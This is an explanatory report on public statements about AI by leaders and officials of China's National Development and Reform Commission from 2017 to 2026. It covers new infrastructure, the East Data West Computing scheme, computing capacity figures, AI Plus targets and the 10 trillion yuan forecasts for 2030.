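# What the leaders of China's National Development and Reform Commission have said about AI, 2017–2026

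## Who speaks for the NDRC, and how much weight each statement carries

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, 国家发展改革委) is the ministry that drafts China's economic plans and steers the country's major investment. It grew out of the State Planning Commission of 1952, which Chinese leaders modelled on the Soviet planning agency Gosplan, and has had its present name since 2003. It is formally one of many ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, but is nicknamed the "mini State Council" because its work overlaps with that of nearly every other ministry.

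The list of duties that 国家发展改革委 (2017) published with its 2017 budget begins with drafting and carrying out national development strategy, medium- and long-term plans and annual plans. The NDRC must also reconcile any plan that calls for central government investment or involves major projects. The English translators of the NDRC's *National Development and Reform Commission Budget (2017)* (2017) described its economic powers as "very broad" and said they included setting prices for certain commodities.

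The NDRC deals with AI as a planning problem. Data centres need land, electricity and finance, and a new industry needs a place in the Five-Year Plan, the medium-term plan that the NDRC drafts. Rules on what a chatbot may output come mainly from a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The NDRC was involved in national AI policy early. At a briefing held on 21 July 2017 by 国务院新闻办 (2017), the State Council's press office, the vice-minister of science and technology Li Meng said that his ministry, the NDRC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering had written the country's new national AI plan with several hundred experts. But all three officials who presented the plan that day came from the science ministry.

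### The two chairs

The premier nominates the NDRC's chair, and China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), or its Standing Committee approves the nominee. The Standing Committee approved He Lifeng on 24 February 2017, according to Caixin's *NDRC Deputy Named Agency’s New Leader* (2017). He Lifeng, a deputy head of the NDRC since June 2014, replaced Xu Shaoshi, who had stepped down at 65. At the NDRC, He Lifeng had worked on projects in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad.

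He Lifeng left the NDRC in March 2023 and became a vice premier on 12 March, in charge of economic and financial affairs. Since October 2023 he has also run the office of the Party's Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission. He made his later remarks on AI as a more senior leader, so they do not count as NDRC statements.

Zheng Shanjie took over as chair on 12 March 2023 and is also secretary of the NDRC's Party group. He worked in a factory for some fifteen years, then headed the planning commissions of Xiamen city and Fujian province. He was also a deputy head of the National Energy Administration before he governed Zhejiang and led the Party in Anhui. He was still chair on 6 November 2026, when he met the heads of five private companies (凤凰网, *国家发展改革委主任郑栅洁，和5位企业负责人座谈*, 2026). Zheng turned 65 that month, the age at which Xu left.

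### Spokespersons and department officials

Below the chair, the spokesperson is the official who regularly speaks for the NDRC. Zhao Chenxin led the monthly press conference in December 2016, two months before He Lifeng's term began (国家发展改革委, *国家发改委12月份定时定主题新闻发布会实录*, 2016). Meng Wei led the first press conference of 2020 (国家发展改革委, 2020) and was spokesperson in November 2022 (China Daily, *国家发改委:一系列稳经济举措将在四季度集中显效 NDRC push to speed up steps for stability*, 2022). She still held the role on 19 April 2023, five weeks into Zheng's term, when *国家发改委:出台务实管用政策措施 巩固经济向好势头* (陈 and 王, 2023) reported her remarks.

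Li Chao, a deputy director of the Policy Research Office, spoke at the press conference of 31 October 2025 (Zhitongcaijing, *National Development and Reform Commission*, 2025). Xu's *NDRC* (2026) gave her title as spokesperson in May 2026, and she had the same title that November. These are dates of appearances rather than appointments, and they leave gaps from 2017 to 2019 and from mid-2023 to the autumn of 2025.

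Much of the detail on AI comes from less well-known officials. Wu Hao, who headed the department for innovation and high technology, gave the NDRC's definition of "new infrastructure" in April 2020. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC opened a series of briefings on the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Li Chao presided, according to the notice in 中金在线's *国家发展改革委举行奋进“十五五”系列新闻发布会 介绍培育壮大新动能有关情况* (2026). Two deputy heads of the high-technology department, Ren Zhongbao and Wang Ruomeng, joined her on the panel, as did a deputy head of the regional department and an official of the National Data Administration. Reporters from more than fifty outlets asked them about AI Plus (the government's initiative to spread AI through the economy), the "orderly development" of AI and cooperation with other countries.

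*国家发改委密集举行发布会 释放“十五五”大量信息* (吴, 2026) covers all five briefings in the series, which together show the division of labour. Ren forecast that output of the "emerging pillar industries" would pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030. Li Chao, speaking for the commission as a whole, said that China must hold its "rice bowls" of grain and energy firmly in its own hands. The deputy department heads are the best starting point for figures because they handle the policy work directly, although they are among the lowest-ranking officials in the news coverage.

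### Where they speak

The NDRC's most important text is the plan report, which it submits on the State Council's behalf to the NPC's annual session, normally in March. The report reviews how the previous year's economic plan was carried out and sets out a draft plan for the coming year, and the delegates vote on it. Its numbers matter because the NDRC has to report on them a year later. In March 2017, foreign reporters picked out the numbers on heavy industry. China Daily's *From overseas media* (2017) relayed a Reuters story on the NDRC's plan to cut steelmaking capacity by 50 million tonnes that year and coal output by over 150 million tonnes.

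During the same session the chair meets the press, which is an outsider's best yearly chance to hear the chair answer a question. He Lifeng did so on 6 March 2017, ten days after his appointment, and again on 6 March in 2018 and 2019. The NDRC held the 2019 event under its own name, and China Daily's *Highlights of news conference of NDRC* (2019) lists two vice-chairs who answered questions with him. Zheng appeared on 6 March 2025 at what China Daily's *Highlights of news conference on economy* (2025) described as a press conference on the economy, and he spoke to reporters on 6 March 2026.

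The regular press conferences run through the rest of the year, and the spokesperson does most of the talking. Zhao covered six subjects in December 2016, and Meng Wei covered seven in January 2020 before she took a question. The digital economy sometimes came up under other subjects. Zhao's electricity figures, for example, showed that power use in information transmission, computer services and software rose by 15.38 per cent in the first eleven months of 2016, against 4.96 per cent for the country as a whole. By 2026 the NDRC was holding both monthly conferences and conferences on a single topic. The schedule in 第一财经's *一线发布丨国家发展改革委就夯实发展支撑有关情况举行新闻发布会* (2026) includes monthly conferences in June and July, one on freight trains to Europe in July and one on services in September.

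Zheng also holds closed meetings with private firms and with economists, after which the NDRC publishes a readout, its own summary of the discussion. According to 上游新闻's *国家发改委主任郑栅洁与5家企业面对面，释放重要信号* (2026), a session in September 2026 was the eighth with private firms that year. Zheng said on 20 August 2026 that the NDRC meets private firms because they feel the effects of policy directly, and regular contact with them helps it make policy more precise, as reported in 新京报's *郑栅洁：希望广大民营企业家在新旧动能转换过程中把握市场机遇* (2026).

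These readouts can include franker comments on the economy than one might expect. On 6 November Zheng acknowledged external shocks and the problem of strong supply and weak demand, and the companies asked for action against disorderly competition. The readouts contain little about AI. The term appears in neither the August nor the November readout, and computing appears only as part of the "six networks", the 2026 investment programme for water, power, computing, communications, urban underground pipes and logistics.

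### A test for reading a statement

NDRC officials work under instructions about what their words are for. At a Party group meeting that 刘 (2026), in *国家发展改革委党组传达学习贯彻党的二十届五中全会精神*, reported on 3 November 2026, with Zheng in the chair, the leadership told the whole commission to be the "main force" in studying and explaining Xi Jinping's economic thought. Staff were to grasp the strategic intentions of the Party centre, carry out its decisions and serve as good advisers. Repeating the leadership's words is part of the job. Anyone who wants to know what the NDRC itself adds has to take a statement apart, and three questions help:

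1. Had the Party leadership or the State Council already fixed this wording?
2. Is this a figure or target that the NDRC supplied?
3. Is this an unscripted answer?

Readers can check for fixed wording by looking for the phrase in earlier texts from higher authorities, such as summaries of Politburo meetings, Central Committee decisions, the premier's annual work report and the Five-Year Plan. Li Chao's rice bowl image is easy to trace because Xi has long used it for both grain and energy. A match means the statement is good evidence of national policy but poor evidence of anything new at the NDRC. Matching phrases are still somewhat useful because officials choose which approved phrases to repeat and in what order, and a phrase that drops out from one March to the next may be worth noticing.

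The NDRC drafts many of the texts that set official wording. An NDRC official who quotes the 2017 AI plan is quoting both the State Council, which issued it, and the NDRC, which helped write it. Readers can rarely tell from public statements who thought of a phrase first.

The figures that NDRC officials cite also carry different weight. In January 2020 Meng Wei reported that China's output had grown by 6.1 per cent in 2019, a number from the National Bureau of Statistics. She also reported that the NDRC had approved 157 fixed-asset investment projects worth about 1.33 trillion yuan. Only the project count came from the NDRC's own work, and it records approvals already made. Forecasts are less certain. Zheng told reporters on 6 March 2026 that he expected new government-led investment to exceed 7 trillion yuan, according to MNI's *China's 2026 GDP Growth Likely CNY6 Trillion* (2026). That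 figure is not an AI budget, because he named AI as one field among several, along with transport, consumption, the low-altitude economy (drones and light aircraft), education and medical care.

Unscripted answers are the hardest to find, and even a live answer can in substance repeat an official text, as He Lifeng's did at his press conference on 6 March 2018. In the transcript, 环球网's *何立峰:2017年人均GDP增量达到900美金左右* (2018), a reporter from the state news agency Xinhua asked whether he agreed that the economy had bottomed out. He Lifeng thanked the press at some length, said the premier had analysed the economy thoroughly the day before, and offered to share a little of what he had learned from the premier's report. He then turned to the previous year's results.

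These three categories can't be ranked on a single scale, because fixed wording has the most authority but reveals the least about the NDRC, while a spontaneous remark might reveal a good deal without committing anyone. Figures are probably the most useful for following the NDRC's own thinking on AI, because somebody in a department had to work them out and other people can check them later.

### The test applied: 10 June 2026

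On 10 June 2026 Zheng met a group of economists, including Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, CCID research institute head Zhang Li, and chief economists from Chinese and foreign securities firms. The NDRC published its readout the same day, and the financial site Wallstreetcn carried it under the headline *郑栅洁：全面实施“人工智能+”行动 深入整治“内卷式”竞争*. This translates roughly as "Zheng Shanjie: fully implement AI Plus, deepen the campaign against involution-style competition", which on its own could suggest a speech about AI. "Involution-style competition" is the official term for price wars and duplicate investment that leave an industry without profit.

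Zheng began with the state of the economy, then cited the Politburo meeting of 28 April and promised that the NDRC would carry out the decisions of the Party centre and the State Council. In the long list that followed, he mentioned planning of the computing network in a clause on investment, between the electricity grid and next-generation communications. AI Plus came later, after trade-in subsidies for consumer goods, as part of building a "modern industrial system". He put the campaign against involution-style competition in a clause on reform and the national market, and did not connect it with AI.

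By the test, nearly all of this is fixed wording, as Zheng signalled by citing the Politburo first. The readout gives no sum for computing, no target for AI use and no deadline. Zheng reportedly talked with the economists in depth, but the NDRC published none of the exchange, so the readout contains no unscripted answers. It includes the economists' praise, including their view that AI and other new technologies were developing faster. It omits their account of the economy's "prominent difficulties", apart from the headings under which they made suggestions.

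The readout is therefore weak evidence for any new decision on AI in June 2026, but decent evidence that AI stood some way down the approved order of business, under two separate headings. Its last line lists the head of the high-technology department among those present on 10 June, whereas the NDRC listed nobody from that department at the meetings with private firms on 20 August and 6 November.

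## Computing power and AI as infrastructure

He Lifeng chaired the NDRC while AI was becoming a national priority, but he said little about AI as such at his best-documented public appearances. An, Han and colleagues (2017) reported for Xinhua that at his first NPC press conference, on 6 March 2017, he and two deputies answered questions on growth, prices, cuts in industrial capacity and the Belt and Road. He Lifeng argued that without a certain rate of growth, a country of nearly 1.4 billion people would struggle to create enough jobs. Xinhua's *NDRC gives press conference* (2018) shows that the "innovation" in that year's official theme referred to "macro-economic control", meaning how the government steers the economy.

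The closest thing to a digital topic at the March 2019 event was 5G, which deputy Ning Jizhe listed alongside used cars, energy-saving appliances and elderly care as ways to support consumption, according to China Daily's bilingual highlights. He Lifeng spoke about a science and technology centre for the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao region. He also said that government money would go to urban public services and gaps in social provision, and that there would be no flood of stimulus.

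Three months before He Lifeng gave that answer in March 2019, Xi Jinping had called for faster construction of "new infrastructure" such as 5G, AI and the industrial internet, at the annual conference where the leadership sets economic policy. Xi recalled this in an October 2021 speech on the digital economy, published in the Party journal Qiushi in January 2022, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping's Speech to the Politburo Study Session on the Digital Economy* (2022). The phrase was therefore available to He Lifeng, but the highlights of his answers don't include it. Highlights leave a lot out, so he may have used it somewhere in the session, but it was evidently not his main message.

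On 28 October 2022, He Lifeng told the NPC Standing Committee that China's digital economy had "infinite possibilities". Jiang notes in *China’s State Council reiterates policy support to bolster country’s digital economy* that he was presenting a State Council report. He was speaking about the whole digital economy rather than AI specifically. The NDRC got the idea of AI as infrastructure from Xi, and a department head worked out what it covered.

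### The definition of April 2020

In March 2020, with the economy badly hit by Covid-19, the Politburo Standing Committee urged faster construction of 5G networks and data centres. The term "new infrastructure" quickly became common, but people used it for different things. China Daily attributed to the NDRC a list of seven items: 5G base stations, extra-high-voltage power supply, high-speed and urban rail, charging points for electric vehicles, big data centres, AI and the industrial internet.

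Wu Hao, head of the high-technology department, offered something more orderly at a press conference on 20 April. He described new infrastructure as a system built on information networks and driven by technological innovation, which provides services such as digital transformation and "intelligent upgrades". Xinhua's *China defines meaning of "new infrastructure" to energize economic development* (2020) gives his three classes:

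- **Information infrastructure** comes out of the new generation of information technology. It has three branches: communication networks (5G, the internet of things, satellite internet), "new technology infrastructure" (AI, cloud computing, blockchain) and computing infrastructure (data centres and intelligent computing centres).
- **Converged infrastructure** is older infrastructure that operators have upgraded with the internet, big data and AI, such as intelligent transport and smart energy.
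- **Innovation infrastructure** supports scientific research and product development and has a public-welfare character, such as major research facilities.

AI therefore appears in two classes, as infrastructure in its own right in the first and as a tool for improving other infrastructure in the second. A computing centre that trains language models belongs to the first class, in the computing branch, because Wu named intelligent computing centres there. A power grid whose operator uses AI to forecast demand belongs to the second class, under smart energy, because the grid was already infrastructure before AI was added.

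Other cases are harder to classify. A supercomputer in a public laboratory that trains models for scientists could go in the third class because of its purpose, or in the first because of its equipment. It is also unclear what besides computers counts as AI infrastructure. An AI model might be a shared platform that thousands of firms build on, or one company's product, and Wu's definition has no rule for telling the two apart. An ordinary high-voltage line that feeds a data centre appears in the seven-item list but has no obvious place in Wu's classes.

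Wu said that the scope of "new infrastructure" was "not static" and that the NDRC would keep studying it. The Chinese text in China Energy Portal's *NDRC clarifies the scope of “New Infrastructure” for the first time* (2020) also presents the definition as the result of preliminary research. By the test for reading NDRC statements, the phrase "new infrastructure" was fixed wording from above, but the three classes look like the NDRC's own work.

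The classes mattered because the NDRC attached policies to them. Wu promised guidelines, easier market access, faster project construction and better coordination between departments. *China Defines 'New Infrastructure' to Boost Economy* (Shen, 2020) highlighted the plans for 5G and big data centres. Investors also responded, with shares in data-centre companies rising 3.34 per cent the next day and those in cloud computing firms 1.97 per cent, according to China Daily's *New infrastructure projects expected to boost economy* (2020).

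The figure that circulated with the announcement, investment of more than 1 trillion yuan in 2020, came from the brokerage GF Securities, not the NDRC. It covered high-speed railways and vehicle chargers as well as data centres, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI. On the day Wu spoke, Alibaba's cloud business announced that it would invest 200 billion yuan over three years in cloud operating systems, servers, chips and networks, according to Xinhua.

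Wu's plan to speed up construction of a "nationally integrated big data centre" turned out to matter more than the definition. He had sorted facilities by type, but in this plan he was already describing a system with parts in different places.

### East Data, West Computing

The NDRC and three other central bodies launched that system on 17 February 2022 under the name "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算). Much of China's data comes from the rich, crowded east, where land and electricity are expensive. The west has more of both, including a lot of wind and solar power. The four bodies approved eight national computing hubs across the east and west, containing ten clusters of data centres. The name follows the pattern of two older schemes that carry water from south to north and electricity from west to east.

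Some computing work has to stay near its users because signals take time to cross the country. Stock exchanges and video calls need computers nearby, while backups and offline analysis can run thousands of kilometres away. Remote sites also suit training AI models, since no customer is waiting for each step, but they are less well suited to answering users' questions with the finished model.

The NDRC's high-technology department gave four reasons for the scheme at its launch: to raise the country's total computing capacity, to use more green electricity, to bring in investment and to spread development to poorer regions. All but the first are aims one would expect from a planning ministry, and would apply almost equally well to other infrastructure, such as railways or dams.

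*Promoting the Healthy Development of the Digital Economy in China* (2022), which Qiushi published in English two weeks after the launch, makes the NDRC's broader case. The commission signed it as a body, so the wording can't be attributed to He Lifeng. The article describes new infrastructure as "the material basis and essential support" for new technologies and industries, and calls for a system of national integrated big data centres, including the ten clusters. AI appears mostly as one of the "core industries of the digital economy", alongside big data and the internet of things. The core industries together made up 7.8 per cent of GDP in 2020, a figure the State Council also used in its 2021–25 plan for the digital economy.

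Energy use gets less attention in the article's text than one might expect, but the caption to a photograph of a liquid-cooled computing node gives a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.1 or lower. This is the total electricity a data centre consumes divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. At 1.1, cooling and other overheads add 10 per cent to the electricity the computers use. According to the caption, this is a 20 per cent improvement on air cooling, which implies a figure of nearly 1.4 with air cooling. A cool climate also lowers the overhead, which is another argument for some of the western and northern sites.

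### Chips and capacity: the report of October 2022

He Lifeng addressed the NPC Standing Committee on 28 October 2022, three weeks after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. More data centres would be of limited use without chips. Jiang linked the new policy commitments to those restrictions and described an eight-part programme that included core technologies, digital infrastructure, industrial clusters and data security.

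The NDRC released a report on the digital economy on 16 November. It gives the same counts of international agreements as the October report (16 memoranda on the "Digital Silk Road" and 24 arrangements on e-commerce), so it is very probably the text He Lifeng presented. Global Times' *NDRC issues report on digital transformation, targets core technology breakthroughs* (2022) gives the fullest account in English of its passages on AI. The NDRC listed AI among the fields for concentrated research, along with integrated circuits, displays, software, big data and cloud computing. It also wanted to cultivate internationally competitive companies in AI and advanced computing that own their key technologies. Its stated aim was to break through "bottleneck" technologies, the usual official term for things China has to buy from foreign suppliers who might stop selling.

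The report's criticism of the sector was mild. Xinhua's *China to redouble efforts to develop digital economy* (2022) paraphrases it as an acknowledgment that the sector's "strength and quality" could improve. The remedies began with core technologies and infrastructure. The long-term goal was a mature market system for the digital economy by 2035, with China's digital industrial system among the world's leaders. Neither news account contains a target for computing capacity.

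China's computing capacity was growing quickly. At the end of 2022 the country had more than 6.5 million standard data-centre racks, and the number had grown by over 30 per cent a year for five years, according to the official survey *数字中国发展报告（2022年）* (2023). The survey also put the computing power of data centres in operation at more than 180 EFLOPS, second in the world. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, told a forum in Beijing in March 2024 that the total exceeded 230 EFLOPS at the end of 2023 (the China Development Research Foundation published a summary). It reached 280 EFLOPS in 2024, according to the administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025).

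CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives a figure of 1.59 million PFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) for the end of 2025, also from the National Data Administration. That is more than five times the previous year's total for all computing, which is implausible because the new figure covers only "intelligent" computing, the kind used for AI. The two figures probably assume different numerical precision. The 2024 total counts calculations on 32-bit numbers, while AI chips do much of their work on shorter numbers and can process far more of them per second. Comparing the two figures directly would greatly overstate the growth.

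### The computing network under Zheng Shanjie

Soon after Zheng took over, the National Data Administration opened in October 2023 under the NDRC's management to take on this work. Its head, Liu Liehong, also sits in the NDRC's Party group. In December 2023 the two bodies and three other central agencies issued guidelines for a "national integrated computing network", which would connect the 2022 hubs into one system so that a user in one city could draw on spare capacity in another.

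According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, Liu Liehong told the China Development Forum in March 2025 that recent progress in AI came from algorithms, computing power and data working together, and from advances in "intelligent scheduling", which allows efficient coordination of computing resources. Scheduling here means deciding which machine does which job. A grid operator does roughly the same with power stations, but computing is harder to pool because software written for one company's chips may run badly or not at all on another's.

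By then, "national integrated computing power network" was also a standard phrase at a higher level of government. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing called for such a network at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou in April 2025, according to China Daily. NDRC officials who used the phrase after that were repeating the cabinet's line.

In 2026 the computing network became one of the "six networks", and Li Chao explained the programme on 22 May. She called these networks, together with five other areas such as low-altitude infrastructure, the "hard support" for modernisation. She said they would raise domestic demand in the short term and later help upgrade supply and demand together. She also said the networks would be worth more together than separately, and Xu reports her formula for this, "1+1>2". Computing and power are the obvious pair, since a data centre's location affects whether it strains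 the grid or can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted.

Li Chao gave figures for two of the six. She expected more than 5 trillion yuan of investment in the power grid during 2026–2030, and about 5 trillion in underground pipes, enough to build or renovate some 770,000 kilometres. Xu's account has no figure for computing, but Li chose the grid and the pipes as examples, so the NDRC may still have one. Without that figure, the 10 trillion yuan can't be treated as an AI budget. The grid investment would also be needed for renewable energy and rural supply even without AI.

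Li Chao said the NDRC would next issue plans with annual targets and keep a rolling queue of projects, with one batch under construction while officials prepared the next and planned those after it. It would also line up government funds, policy loans, private capital, land and environmental approvals. The idea had moved a long way since 2020, when Wu Hao explained which facilities counted as new infrastructure. Li Chao was describing how to build computing as a utility that the state makes sure is available, much as it does with water.

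Li Chao said that China was guiding domestic large models to adapt to domestic computing chips, to keep the technology under its own control, a condition that Wu's definition did not include. This addresses the "bottleneck" problem of October 2022. It may also help with scheduling, because a network of mixed chips is useful only if the models can run on them.

### Idle and duplicated data centres

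Planners can overbuild computing power like any other utility, and computing equipment loses value much faster than water pipes. After the surge of construction in 2023 and 2024, Chinese and foreign news outlets reported that many new AI computing centres were partly or largely idle. Local governments still had reasons to build them, because a data centre counts as investment, attracts subsidies and makes a city look modern even if it has few customers.

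The NDRC saw the risk of overbuilding early. At the launch of East Data, West Computing, it set a minimum average occupancy of 65 per cent for data centres in the ten clusters and drew physical boundaries around the clusters to stop construction from spreading. The occupancy figure is probably the most useful number in the commission's statements on this subject, because outsiders could in principle check it. Its weakness is that occupancy measures how full the racks are, so a rack full of idle servers still counts as occupied.

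The national capacity figures have the same problem. They measure what the machines could do if they all ran, so an underused centre adds as much to the 280 EFLOPS as a busy one with the same equipment. Hours of use would be a far better guide to whether the country has built too much.

The commission's later answer to spare capacity was to connect the centres in a network, so that those in the west could run computing jobs from the east. This is reasonable when the problem is that customers and machines are in different places. It helps less when a centre has outdated chips or poor software, and not at all when it duplicates capacity nobody needs. In those cases the NDRC would have to stop projects before construction, which would be consistent with its wider warnings about crowding into AI and robotics.

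On 15 September 2026 Zheng was still urging private business to invest in emerging industries and "new infrastructure", this time at a meeting with five private firms, including the data-centre company Range Technology (润泽科技). The companies asked for easier approvals, wider financing and help in putting existing assets to better use, according to the readout in National Business Daily (2026). The readout doesn't link the last request to any one firm, so it may not have concerned data centres. Four days earlier the same newspaper had run a headline about the single national network and a new round of competition between cities in computing power.

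## AI as a source of growth: new quality productive forces and AI Plus

Building a data centre adds to GDP, but for AI to keep adding to growth afterwards, factories, offices and households have to put the computers to good use. NDRC officials hope this will happen, and they describe it in three terms that they often use together: "new drivers of growth", "new quality productive forces" and "AI Plus".

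### What the terms mean

"New drivers of growth" (新动能) is the oldest of these terms. Li Keqiang's government used it from the mid-2010s to describe the industries and business models that it hoped would replace property, coal and steel as sources of growth.

"New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is Xi Jinping's term. Wenhui Daily (2024) traces it from a provincial inspection tour in 2023 to that December's economic policy conference, a Politburo study session and the NPC session of March 2024. On 7 September 2023, at a meeting on reviving the north-east, Xi called for new energy, new materials, advanced manufacturing and electronic information to speed up the formation of new quality productive forces and strengthen the new drivers of growth. He did not name AI. China Daily's bilingual version translates the term as "new productivity boosters", so a search for the later standard translation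 will miss the sentence.

Xi gave the Politburo a fuller definition of new quality productive forces on 31 January 2024, in a speech that a Shanghai Jiao Tong University study pack reproduces from Xinhua. He described them as led by innovation and breaking with the traditional path of growth. He said their core hallmark is a large rise in total factor productivity, meaning output growth that additional labour and capital can't explain.

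AI Plus (人工智能+) is a government programme whose name is modelled on the "Internet Plus" programme of 2015. *"Artificial Intelligence +" Empowers the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* (2024) notes that it entered the premier's work report in March 2024. The article also gives the usual argument for connecting AI Plus with new quality productive forces, which is that AI raises efficiency, cuts costs and creates new kinds of value.

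Suppose an official scheme encourages a steelworks to buy software that adjusts its furnaces. The scheme is part of AI Plus, and the software company is one of the "new drivers". If the steelworks then makes more steel with the same labour and capital, it has achieved the kind of growth that Xi's term "new quality productive forces" describes. Officials are often less careful, and use Xi's term and "new drivers" almost interchangeably.

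### Zheng's statements in 2024 and 2025

On 3 March 2024, two days before the NPC session opened, the NDRC announced that Zheng had visited AI companies and research institutes in Beijing. The South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions' 2024* (2024) lists Baidu, 4Paradigm, Baichuan, Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (Zhiyuan). Most were developing large language models when Chinese developers were trailing OpenAI.

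Zheng urged them to step up research, "expand industry-enabling applications" and speed up the industry's "high-quality development". He announced no funding or target, and the NDRC published no further details. The visit shows that the chair wanted to be seen with model developers that week. His remark about applications anticipated AI Plus, which the premier introduced two days later.

At the NPC press conference on 6 March 2024, Zheng defended the growth target of about 5 per cent as one that China could reach with determined effort. According to Qingdao Evening News, he used the older term "new drivers" for one of the areas in which the quality of growth had already improved, alongside technological innovation and the environment.

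On 24 March he devoted a whole speech to Xi's term "new quality productive forces" at the China Development Forum in Beijing, where the heads of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Asian Development Bank also spoke. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he presented these forces partly as an invitation to investors, with "unlimited" market opportunities. He said China had the conditions for them, including a growing pool of skilled people, rising spending on science, and customers whose demand for better products pushes suppliers to innovate. China Daily's *China's high-quality development creates opportunities for int'l businesses* (2024) reports that he also promised to upgrade traditional industries as well as foster emerging ones, which made the term broad enough to cover most of industrial policy.

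A year later, on 6 March 2025, he announced that China would soon set up a national venture capital guidance fund, according to Global Times' *China to set up national venture capital guidance fund* (2025). Ouyang and Zhou (2025), in *Fresh measures set to help create new growth drivers*, quote him as saying that the fund would help innovative companies become stronger and larger.

The 1 trillion yuan is the capital that the fund should attract from local governments and private investors over 20 years, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025). That averages 50 billion yuan a year, which AI has to share with robotics and other advanced technologies. For comparison, the finance minister put China's government spending on science and technology in 2026 at nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, as Yangtse Evening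 Post reported.

NDRC's *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), the English version of the 2026 plan report, records that the fund had set up three regional funds by the end of 2025, with sub-funds and direct investments in AI and other fields. In March 2026 Zheng also promised a national fund for mergers and acquisitions, according to MNI. This second fund would help venture investors find buyers for their stakes, which they need to sell before they can back new companies.

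### The AI Plus targets

The State Council issued its main AI Plus document in August 2025. It set targets for the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It also set a goal for China to enter a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035.

These targets have no stated denominator. Reaching 70 per cent would be easy if it meant new phones with an AI assistant, but very hard if it meant factories running AI agents in production. The NDRC counted more than 600 million users of large models at the end of 2025, or about 43 per cent of the population. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30 per cent of larger manufacturers were using AI by then, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Both are reasonable measures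 of adoption, but they put China at quite different distances from the 2027 target.

In the glossary of the 2026 plan report, the NDRC called AI Plus a strategic decision of the Party centre that covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. It also said that the authorities had issued detailed guidelines for ten sectors. The report omits the 70 and 90 per cent targets, which is surprising because the first is due in 2027.

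### AI in the 2026 plan report

The Chinese text of the NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026) mentions AI (人工智能) 47 times in the draft given to delegates on 5 March. It mentions new quality productive forces seven times, three of them in the glossary.

| Part of the report | Mentions of AI | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Review of 2025 | 9 | A field where China leads, an emerging industry, a target for venture funds, a tool for public tenders |
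| Requirements, main targets and macroeconomic policy for 2026 | 0 | None |
| Tasks for 2026, main text | 11 | AI Plus, test bases, open-source communities, university colleges, foreign cooperation, safety and jobs |
| Box on upgrading heavy industry | 4 | Software that adjusts production processes |
| Box on AI Plus | 19 | Something to spread through six fields |
| Glossary | 4 | Definitions |

The total exaggerates AI's prominence, because two-fifths of the mentions are in one box, where the term appears in almost every line. The zero in the table is more informative. The NDRC justified its growth target of 4.5 to 5 per cent partly by the rise of "new drivers", but it didn't name AI or estimate how much AI would add to GDP. It also admitted, in its list of the economy's problems, that emerging industries still needed to do more to drive growth.

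The box on heavy industry has the clearest account of how AI might raise productivity. Steel, metals, building materials, petrochemical and chemical plants would collect data on their operations in real time. AI models would then adjust the process to keep energy use, water use and carbon emissions within the best range. This is a modest use of AI, but a plant can measure the effect by comparing its energy bills before and after.

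The report takes some of its wording directly from Xi. It twice calls for developing new quality productive forces "in line with local conditions", a phrase he used with the Jiangsu delegation at the NPC on 5 March 2024. The premier's work report had meanwhile introduced another term, new forms of "smart economy", which Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026) presented as a step beyond AI Plus.

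### The 10 trillion yuan figures

Zheng gave his best-known AI forecast at the NPC press conference on 6 March 2026. He said AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan (about 1.45 trillion US dollars) by the end of the 15th Five-Year Plan in 2030, as reported in Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). CGTN's *China's AI-related industries will grow to over 10 trillion yuan* (2026) gives the dollar figure as 1.4 billion, which is a thousand times too small.

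At the same event he gave another figure of 10 trillion yuan, for six "emerging pillar industries". In CCTV's *China-NPC Briefing/Emerging Industries* (2026), he lists these as chips, aerospace, biomedicine, intelligent robots, newer kinds of energy storage and the low-altitude economy. AI is not on this list or his separate list of six "future industries", though the second list includes "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines.

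In October 2025, Zheng estimated that upgrading traditional industries would create about 10 trillion yuan of additional market over five years. This third figure measures an increase, unlike the other two.

| Subject | 2025 baseline | What 10 trillion yuan measures | Implied growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related industries | None given | Size in 2030 | Unknown |
| Six emerging pillar industries | Just under 6 trillion yuan | Output value in 2030 | About 10.8% a year |
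| Traditional industries | None needed | Market added over five years | Not a growth rate |

Adding these figures together could count some activity twice. A robot maker could count as both an AI-related business and part of a pillar industry, and a chemical plant's new control software could count as both AI and an upgrade to a traditional industry.

The pillar-industry forecast is also ambiguous. Zheng said that output would "double or more", to over 10 trillion yuan. Growth from 6 trillion to 10 trillion in five years requires about 10.8 per cent a year, while doubling requires about 14.9 per cent and would bring the total to nearly 12 trillion. The two statements are compatible, but they set very different standards for success. When Ren Zhongbao of the high-technology department repeated the forecast on 3 November 2026, news reports carried only the lower figure.

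Even at the lower figure, the six industries would grow fast, but from a small base, adding about 0.8 trillion yuan of output a year on average. Zheng expected GDP to grow by more than 6 trillion yuan in 2026, according to MNI, so the six industries would supply at most about 13 per cent of growth on that scale. Their real share would be smaller, because output value includes materials and parts bought from other firms, which GDP does not count twice.

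Zheng gave no 2025 baseline for AI-related industries. The nearest official number is Li Lecheng's figure of more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 for the "core" AI industry, a narrower group of companies. Going from 1.2 trillion to 10 trillion would require growth of about 53 per cent a year, but Zheng did not forecast that rate.

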